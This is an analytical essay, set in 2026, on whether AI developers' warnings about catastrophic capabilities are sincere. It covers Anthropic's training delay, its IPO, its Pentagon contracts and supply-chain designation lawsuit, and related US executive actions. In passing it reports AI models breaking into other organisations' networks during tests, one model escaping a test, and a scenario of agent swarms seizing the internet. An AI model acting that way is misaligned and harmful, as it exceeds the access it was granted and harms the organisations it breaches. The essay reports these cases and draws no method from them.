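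Amodei recommends that governments require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic would wait only 14 on its own. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. The 14 days suggest roughly how much Anthropic will sacrifice alone, compared with the 60 to 90 it considers prudent if its rivals have to wait as well.

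### When caution pays

An act isn't a costly signal if the company gets its money back. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, and closed 15.86% higher, which added about $190 billion to the company's market value. If investors reward caution like this, a developer with a harmless model also has a financial reason to be cautious in public.

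However, one day's trading can't establish that they do. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that analysts thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company, but it also mentions bargain hunters, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Other AI shares rose too, including Alphabet's by 7.4%. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, though Nolan notes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours and that some experts considered them overblown. Investors may have bought the shares because of this frightening reported ability and paid no attention to the company's training schedule.

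*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing another way that caution benefits a developer. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a good way to spread safety measures, but it means that the measures are a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than they appear.

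Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. A forced sacrifice isn't evidence of what a company believes. OpenAI, for instance, paused training in July after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the breach forced the company to pause.

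### A promise dropped

Anthropic has also made a decision that points the other way. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whether or not its competitors stopped too. Such a promise demands almost no sacrifice until the company has to keep it. Keeping it might have shown that Anthropic's warnings were sincere, but the company withdrew it before then, so the promise is little evidence of sincerity.

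This was one of the complaints behind a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The charge that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its words therefore had support from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

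A mismatch between a company's warnings and its actions doesn't prove that the warnings were insincere. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post offers a calculation. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80% chance that things will go well if they build advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If the competitor won't stop, stopping alone would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. A frightened company with those beliefs would drop the promise, and so would a company that was never frightened. Officials can therefore learn less from the decision than Anthropic's critics suppose.

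But the calculation depends entirely on the company's own opinion of how safe it is. The head of every laboratory can believe that theirs is the safest, and at most one can be right. A government that accepted the argument from Anthropic would have no principled reason to reject it from OpenAI.

Calls for everyone to slow down together have a similar weakness. The company making the call loses nothing if nobody agrees, and the leading company keeps its place if everyone does. After Anthropic raised the idea in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine. He said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recounts that when employees of the leading laboratories asked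 Washington for help in July, critics complained that the industry wanted the government to stop work the companies could stop themselves.

The November delay partly answers Giansiracusa, since Anthropic did slow some of its work without waiting for anyone else. But the company can shorten or end the delay at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, had made a more useful demand in September, when he told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. If outsiders can verify a slowdown, they no longer have to guess how much the company is giving up or why it agreed.

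Anthropic has moved some way towards this by giving outside evaluators access similar to its own employees'. A company bluffing about its models would have good reason to keep such people out. But the public evidence is limited to what the evaluators can publish, and when METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was going, Anthropic redacted much of the most informative material.

### The September warnings

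Defenders of the companies also point to timing. They say that if warnings were a way to raise money, companies would issue most of them when looking for investors, and that companies don't do this. But in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time while their chief executives were giving some of their gravest warnings yet.

Veiga reports that Amodei, in his call for a slowdown, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that Altman acknowledged AI could go "very badly". He also spoke at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Two months later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*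 (2026).

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, suggests that what the companies stood to gain from their warnings may be tied to the coming midterm elections and the money they and their investors hoped to make from stock market listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that people were once again discussing extinction while neglecting dangers that already exist, such as military systems that kill people.

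The companies' replies bear on the timing of the warnings and on what the companies have given up. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which would mean that the warnings began before the listing. The claim is true but doesn't explain why the warnings became so much louder in September. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence than another statement, but Altman had already said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI into its July pause.

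The companies also didn't fully control the timing. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing irresponsibly. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Amodei's essay appeared four days later. AP thinks the companies saw Coxon's posts as an opportunity to advertise their own caution. That may be right, but a chief executive who stayed silent that week would have looked evasive.

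Some of Anthropic's reaction was also poor salesmanship. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Few companies would want investors to hear this from a senior employee shortly before a share sale. Amodei's response was smoother. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) sets his statement, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", beside his plan to keep building. By agreeing, he used an accusation against his company to support its policies.

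Other events could also explain the timing of the warnings. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Shoker's complaint about distraction fits this period less well than earlier ones, because Amodei extrapolated his scenario of agents taking over the internet from those break-ins. Elon Musk is a small counterexample to the money theory. SpaceX, which by then included his AI company, raised $75 billion in June, three months before he joined the warnings by referring back to something he had written in 2014.

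Timing is a weak test. AI companies need so much capital that they are often raising money or preparing to. If a company did so for half of every year, about half its warnings would fall in those months by chance. A better test would compare many years of warnings with funding rounds, while allowing for accidents and new models. The events of September show that warnings can peak when companies want money, but they don't show that the need for money caused the peak.

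The listing documents are even less informative than the speeches. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's filing with the US financial regulator devoted 93 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The law requires companies to describe what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue much more easily over a danger the company left out than over one that never arrived. A cautious lawyer would therefore include extinction even if nobody at the company expected it.

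Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so it probably didn't mean the delay to attract buyers for the offering. Amodei had told CNBC on the first day of trading that the company was deliberately developing AI more slowly than it could, which he compared to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200. His statement makes it harder to argue that the company held back possibly unwelcome news until it had the money.

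### The honest advertisement

Suppose a developer did everything its critics could reasonably ask, inviting outsiders to test its model, publishing embarrassing results and accepting a slowdown that others could verify. An official might then become far more confident that the warning was true. In the example above, her estimate of the chance that the model was dangerous would rise from 0.3 to about 0.79.

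If a government official becomes far more confident that a model can break into well-defended networks, she also becomes far more confident that her own intelligence agencies could use it to break into a rival's. Any test of sincerity that strengthens the first belief also strengthens the second, because both depend on the same capability. Signals can help her tell honest developers from bluffers, but the honest ones will give her more reason to want their models. They could avoid this only by keeping quiet about the danger, and then she might first learn of it from an attack.

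## What developers have received from governments

A developer that proves its model is dangerous also gives officials a reason to want it. Critics assume that officials then reward the developer with state patronage, meaning contracts, protection from rivals, help with infrastructure or privileged access. American developers have received each of these since 2025. It is harder to show that their warnings were the reason, because the US government had other reasons to help them.

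### Contracts

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office said it mainly wanted to adopt commercial AI quickly and keep an advantage over adversaries (CDAO, 2025). It also credited the companies with pioneering work on the benefits and risks of AI.

That remark about risks is the closest the announcement comes to the companies' warnings, and the praise also covered xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security* (2025) called xAI the more surprising choice, because its chatbot Grok had recently made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology. Its inclusion suggests that the office did not apply a strict test of how seriously companies took danger.

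The contracts ran for two years. In early 2026, the Pentagon also asked to use the models on classified networks. OpenAI agreed in February, and its amended contract lets company engineers help military commands use the system. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models. The Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, already offered Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it added ChatGPT and Grok in August.

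### Paying developers to forecast danger

A clause in the 2025 contracts is the most direct link between warnings and government business. The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers their own future products might bring. The contracts justify this on the grounds that the developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next. The Pentagon hoped to avoid "strategic surprise".

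If a developer told Pentagon officers that it expected next year's models to be able to shut down a power station without human help, the officers would also learn which company expected to have such a model. Even if the forecast was honest, the Pentagon would have paid for a briefing that also worked as a sales presentation.

The companies also agreed to advise on policy by commenting on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and taking part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Under its contract, Google would "inform" the department's AI strategy and brief it on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military operations, threats and future plans. A supplier in this position can influence what the customer fears and decides to buy. Other defence contractors have long had similar opportunities, but few know so much more than the customer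 about what their next product will do.

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have so far offered little evidence. She thinks the forecasts emphasise risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She calls it a conflict of interest for companies to report on their own products' risks, and a "subversion of democratic processes" for them to settle questions of life and death. She would rely on independent assessors instead. She also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to help design safeguards when their models had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests.

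The conflict of interest is real and is worse in a classified briefing, where no outside expert can correct an exaggeration. But the break-ins partly weaken her other complaint, since they show that at least some of the dangers developers describe aren't speculative. A company whose model has just escaped from a test also knows things an independent assessor may not. The Pentagon could reasonably listen to the company and pay someone else to check its claims.

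The clause shows that officials value developers' forecasts as expertise, but not that the forecasts won the contracts. The companies' main task was to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat, and The Intercept reports no separate price for the forecasting. Another document from the lawsuit suggests that the Pentagon's priorities were more ordinary. In it, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines an instruction. According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon said that this document was a draft and that the final contract omits the phrase, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed the document as the signed version.

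### Claims and requests in the same document

In early 2025, the White House invited comments on what its AI Action Plan should contain. Developers answered in March with claims about national security and requests for help, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes at length.

| Company | Claim | Request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and relief from a "patchwork" of state rules |
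| Google | The world is in a "global AI competition" that policy will decide | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is trying to build powerful dual-use AI, and a shortage of energy could drive American developers abroad | More energy, fewer barriers to rapid deployment, and federal agencies able to test any powerful model quickly |

In the table, OpenAI and Google warn about losing to China rather than about catastrophic capabilities, and a steel company could make much the same argument. Anthropic came closer to warning of catastrophic capabilities when it wrote about the dangers of powerful models, but one of its requests was for government testing, which would apply to its own products too.

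A company that warns its product could help kill millions of people gives officials a reason to regulate it, which is awkward if the company wants fewer rules. The company can argue, however, that the greater danger is an enemy getting the technology first. Amodei combined the warning with this argument in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee to expect "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years and argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

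The companies may have been repeating what the government wanted to hear. President Trump ordered a plan for America's "global AI dominance" in January 2025, and Google's submission two months later welcomed that goal in the same words. The submission is therefore weak evidence that Google persuaded anyone, though it is better evidence that the company knew what the government wanted.

OpenAI and Google didn't get the law they wanted in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that May, but it never became law. In December, Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, which is a slower and less certain way to remove them. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, had publicly opposed the ten-year ban, although it would have benefited the industry. Anthropic is the developer best known for its warnings.

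Developers were more successful on energy. Anthropic's submission asked for 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres needing more than 100 megawatts and to make federal land available for them. But in January, before the companies wrote their submissions, President Biden had ordered agencies to find federal sites for AI data centres. The companies had lobbied earlier too, so they may have influenced both presidents. The faster permits help any company that builds a large data centre, whether or not it has warned of catastrophe.

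### Protection from Chinese developers

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The advisory therefore gave government backing to the companies' terms of service.

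A second proposal would bar Chinese models that anyone can download from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Republican chairs of two House committees recommended it on 20 November, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using such models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. A ban would remove some of the competition on price. But an advisory and a committee report aren't binding, and nobody has estimated how much either is worth to an American developer.

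General rivalry with China explains both measures better than the developers' warnings do. Officials acting mainly on a fear of catastrophe would start with the most capable models, most of which are American, but these measures single out models by who made them or whom their makers copied. The rivalry is also older than most of the warnings. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a Senate hearing in 2018, in which he planned to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, an argument that didn't depend on superintelligence.

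Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) traces the effort to repair relations between the Pentagon and the technology industry to the early 2000s, when China's progress alarmed American foreign-policy experts. In October 2024, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data software to the military, wrote that the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency", referring to the decline of its defence industry and the threat from China.

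Developers' warnings may still have influenced how officials treated the rivalry. Copying a chatbot is normally a commercial matter, but security agencies have more reason to intervene if the chatbot can break into computer networks, as Anthropic said Mythos could. By September, however, officials no longer had to rely on developers for evidence of this ability, because Moonshot's own model, Kimi K3, had taken over a simulated company network in a government test in July.

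Government support for American industry doesn't always favour the companies that give the warnings. The House chairs also wanted to build up American open models. SecurityWeek reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described an "American alternative" to Chinese open models as a priority. Support for open models helps Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, which make them, and creates more competition for Anthropic, which sells access to closed ones.

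In December 2025, Trump also decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers. Amodei, who wants tighter controls, compared this in January to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He has described the question of chip exports as vital to national security, but Trump sided with Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses talk of catastrophe.

### How much the money matters

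Anthropic's two-year Pentagon contract has a ceiling of $200 million, which is small relative to the company's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The ceiling is about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue. If the Pentagon had paid the full amount in equal quarterly installments, each would have been about 0.15%.

The contract was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Six months of the contract would be worth at most $50 million, or 4.3% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 0.3% a year later. An executive deciding in 2025 what to tell the Pentagon would have had more to gain than the 2026 revenue suggests, though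 still not very much.

Anthropic's defence business was larger than this one contract. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that, after the Pentagon blacklisted the company in early 2026, Anthropic told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue from defence work alone was at risk. Its other estimates included an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue. Since the 2025 contract allowed only $100 million a year on average, the larger estimate must include other defence work or contracts that Anthropic expected to win. The executives had reason to choose high figures because they wanted to show the court serious harm. Even $900 million would be less than 6% of the revenue Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026.

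However, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a court filing that recurring revenue from government customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. A company may accept small contracts now because it expects the government to become an enormous customer later, which would give it more reason to impress officials than one would expect from its current revenue.

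Government approval may also be worth more than government purchases. domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that blacklisting could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. He thought it might lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other private firms that depend on the Pentagon's approval. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that the government's attitudes towards the company, as well as its actions, could reduce revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company thinks its reputation may suffer however the court case ends.

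If billions of dollars depend on keeping the government's favour, a developer's safest course is to say what the current government likes to hear. Under President Trump, who scorns warnings of catastrophe, that would mean promising victory over China and not mentioning extinction.

### Companies that gave fewer warnings

The equal ceilings in the Pentagon's 2025 contracts are weak evidence that warnings made no difference. Anthropic had made catastrophic risk central to its public identity and Google was much more reserved, yet both could earn up to $200 million. But all four suppliers had given some warnings, though some more often than others, so there was no silent supplier to compare them with. Even Google's chief executive had acknowledged that people might lose control of AI.

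Companies whose leaders had dismissed the warnings make a better comparison. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* recounts that Meta opened its Llama models to US military and intelligence agencies in 2024, the same year Anthropic began to allow intelligence work. In 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Nvidia's inclusion, despite Huang's contempt for the warnings, shows that a company can win this kind of business without issuing them. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute over how the military could use Claude, so its absence isn't evidence that warnings deterred the Pentagon.

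One company's warnings could also benefit its rivals. Suppose Anthropic persuades the Pentagon that advanced AI is vital, and the Pentagon responds by spending $800 million, divided equally among four developers. The warnings would have worked, but comparing the four awards would show no effect because they would all be the same size. The equal ceilings therefore can't rule out that the warnings helped the industry as a whole. They do suggest that an individual company has less to gain by warning than critics assume. In this example, Anthropic would receive a quarter of the money, and its rivals could receive the rest without issuing warnings that might alarm their customers.

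Critics have better evidence in the access Anthropic once had to classified military networks. Until early 2026, it was the only leading developer whose models the military could use on those networks, according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*. Anthropic was also the most prominent source of warnings, which may have helped by making it look serious about security. A simpler explanation is that it had been eager to work with the military and had formed a partnership with Palantir, which already sold to the government.

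Anthropic's share prospectus also describes its position on safety as a possible liability, warning investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Legal caution may explain the wording, so it doesn't show that warnings about catastrophic AI capabilities have hurt Anthropic more than they helped. But the risk was not remote, because by October 2026 the company had already spent months in court against the Pentagon.

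David Linthicum, a cloud-computing industry analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that anyone who puts trillions of dollars into technology powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. He was telling investors to expect intervention, which is less welcome than a government contract.

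## When governments restrict or coerce developers

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military work, and in June the Commerce Department restricted who could use the company's two most capable models. Officials who believe a company has built something powerful will probably want to use it, but they may not want the company to decide how they use it.

### Two limits on military use

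American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a good working relationship over the next two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic applied looser rules to the military than to ordinary customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations.

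Anthropic still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without human supervision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed bringing Claude to the Pentagon's general AI portal, and officials asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Wildeford explains in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that AI can combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of a person's life, and do so for millions of people at once. On weapons, Amodei said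 Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, which left open the possibility that a later model would be.

The Pentagon had a reasonable principle of its own, that suppliers shouldn't decide how the military uses their products. Wildeford points out that missile makers don't choose the military's targets, and that if every supplier had a veto, company boards would shape military doctrine. Officials also remembered Project Maven, an AI programme for analysing drone footage, which Google left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested.

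A raid in Venezuela increased the mistrust. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. An Anthropic executive asked Anthropic's partner Palantir whether US forces had used Claude in the raid. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that the question alarmed the Pentagon, though Anthropic disputes that it was expressing disapproval. Six days after the raid, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order applied to suppliers regardless of what they had said about the dangers of AI.

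### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Alternatively, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that Washington had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

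Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice, dated 3 March, reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

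The government kept using Anthropic's models. According to the Internet Governance Project, the military used Claude in its attack on Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began using it, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Rostoum calls the designation a negotiating tactic because it punished Anthropic for refusing terms, not for any weakness an enemy could exploit.

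### Two courts

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The laws define the risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress passed because it was concerned in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
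| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won almost all its claims on 27 August | The Pentagon won by two votes to one on 25 September |

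In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. She also noted that Michael's four-page memo, the government's entire rationale, came after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment.

The Washington judges looked further ahead, to future versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever, and that Anthropic could train a new one to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers lawful. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

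Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts of subversion, not openly stated contract limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint on behalf of other contractors.

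Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. After Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March, the administration removed its labels and cleared the way for officials and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three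 major cases since 2018.

### Whether the warnings contributed

The timing suggests that Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe didn't cause the break. The government itself argued in California that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only after he refused their terms. During those years, the Pentagon had given his company a clearance and a contract. The Washington majority likewise found that Anthropic's support for AI regulation hadn't caused its exclusion. The same judges had already named the refusal as the impetus in an order of 8 April, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

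Lin thought the contract dispute alone couldn't explain such a severe punishment. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Officials first raised a possible security risk after the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael complained in his memo of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers also said that, regardless of the contract's terms, the Pentagon would have worried about Anthropic secretly changing its model.

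Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that signing would have spared Anthropic. The company's refusal gave the government the occasion to punish it, and its public statements probably made the punishment harsher. Either way, the relevant statements were mostly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the negotiations. Amodei was telling the Pentagon that Claude made too many mistakes to be trusted with a weapon, not that it could cause mass deaths, and that is a poor way to advertise its military value.

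Warnings may still have contributed indirectly. The fears that led Anthropic to warn about AI also led it to set limits, and the company told the court that dropping those limits would erode its founding purpose. When Hegseth announced the designation, he mocked the company's "effective altruism", a reference to a charitable movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic's association with such concerns may have made officials more hostile.

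Safety researchers often say that developers don't fully understand their own models, and this argument also helped the government in court. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Gregory Katsas called it unpredictable. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so the argument can't explain why it excluded only Anthropic.

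Wildeford reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had both warned of human extinction. They kept their military business, so warning of catastrophe wasn't enough to get a company excluded. But there is no comparison case of a developer that refused the terms and had never warned about catastrophe, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's reputation for warning made its punishment worse.

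### The June executive order

The next intervention was much more closely connected to warnings about capability. On 2 June, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (summarised in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). It gave agencies led by the NSA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The process would include secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and a threshold above which officials would designate it a "covered frontier model".

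Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order leaves agencies to define that threshold. Once a model qualifies, officials ask its developer for access up to 30 days before wider release. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) points out that the order expressly creates no compulsory licence or permit.

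Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but backed out, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). His change of heart reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). So while some developers were asking for stronger rules, other people in the industry could still persuade the president to weaken them.

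A voluntary request can be hard to refuse when it comes from the government. By June, every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic after it rejected the Pentagon's terms. A 30-day wait also matters when developers are competing closely, although a developer could use the time to prepare its launch. The arrangement also has some value for developers, since early access gives them regular contact with the agencies most likely to want their models.

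Anthropic's warnings probably influenced the order. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions it alongside the company's April announcement of Mythos, and it concerns the same abilities that Anthropic had described. But the order's tests cover only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control, which Anthropic had also warned about. Cyberattacks are also the danger that officials could most easily confirm for themselves, so they may have been responding to the evidence as much as to the company.

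### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The June order relied on cooperation, but that month the Commerce Department also sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, requiring the company to get a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere. That included foreign nationals living in the United States, because American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic would presumably have needed licences for some of its own employees.

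The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. A legal briefing they cite, also by Mayer Brown, mentions that the department authorised release to specific trusted partners.

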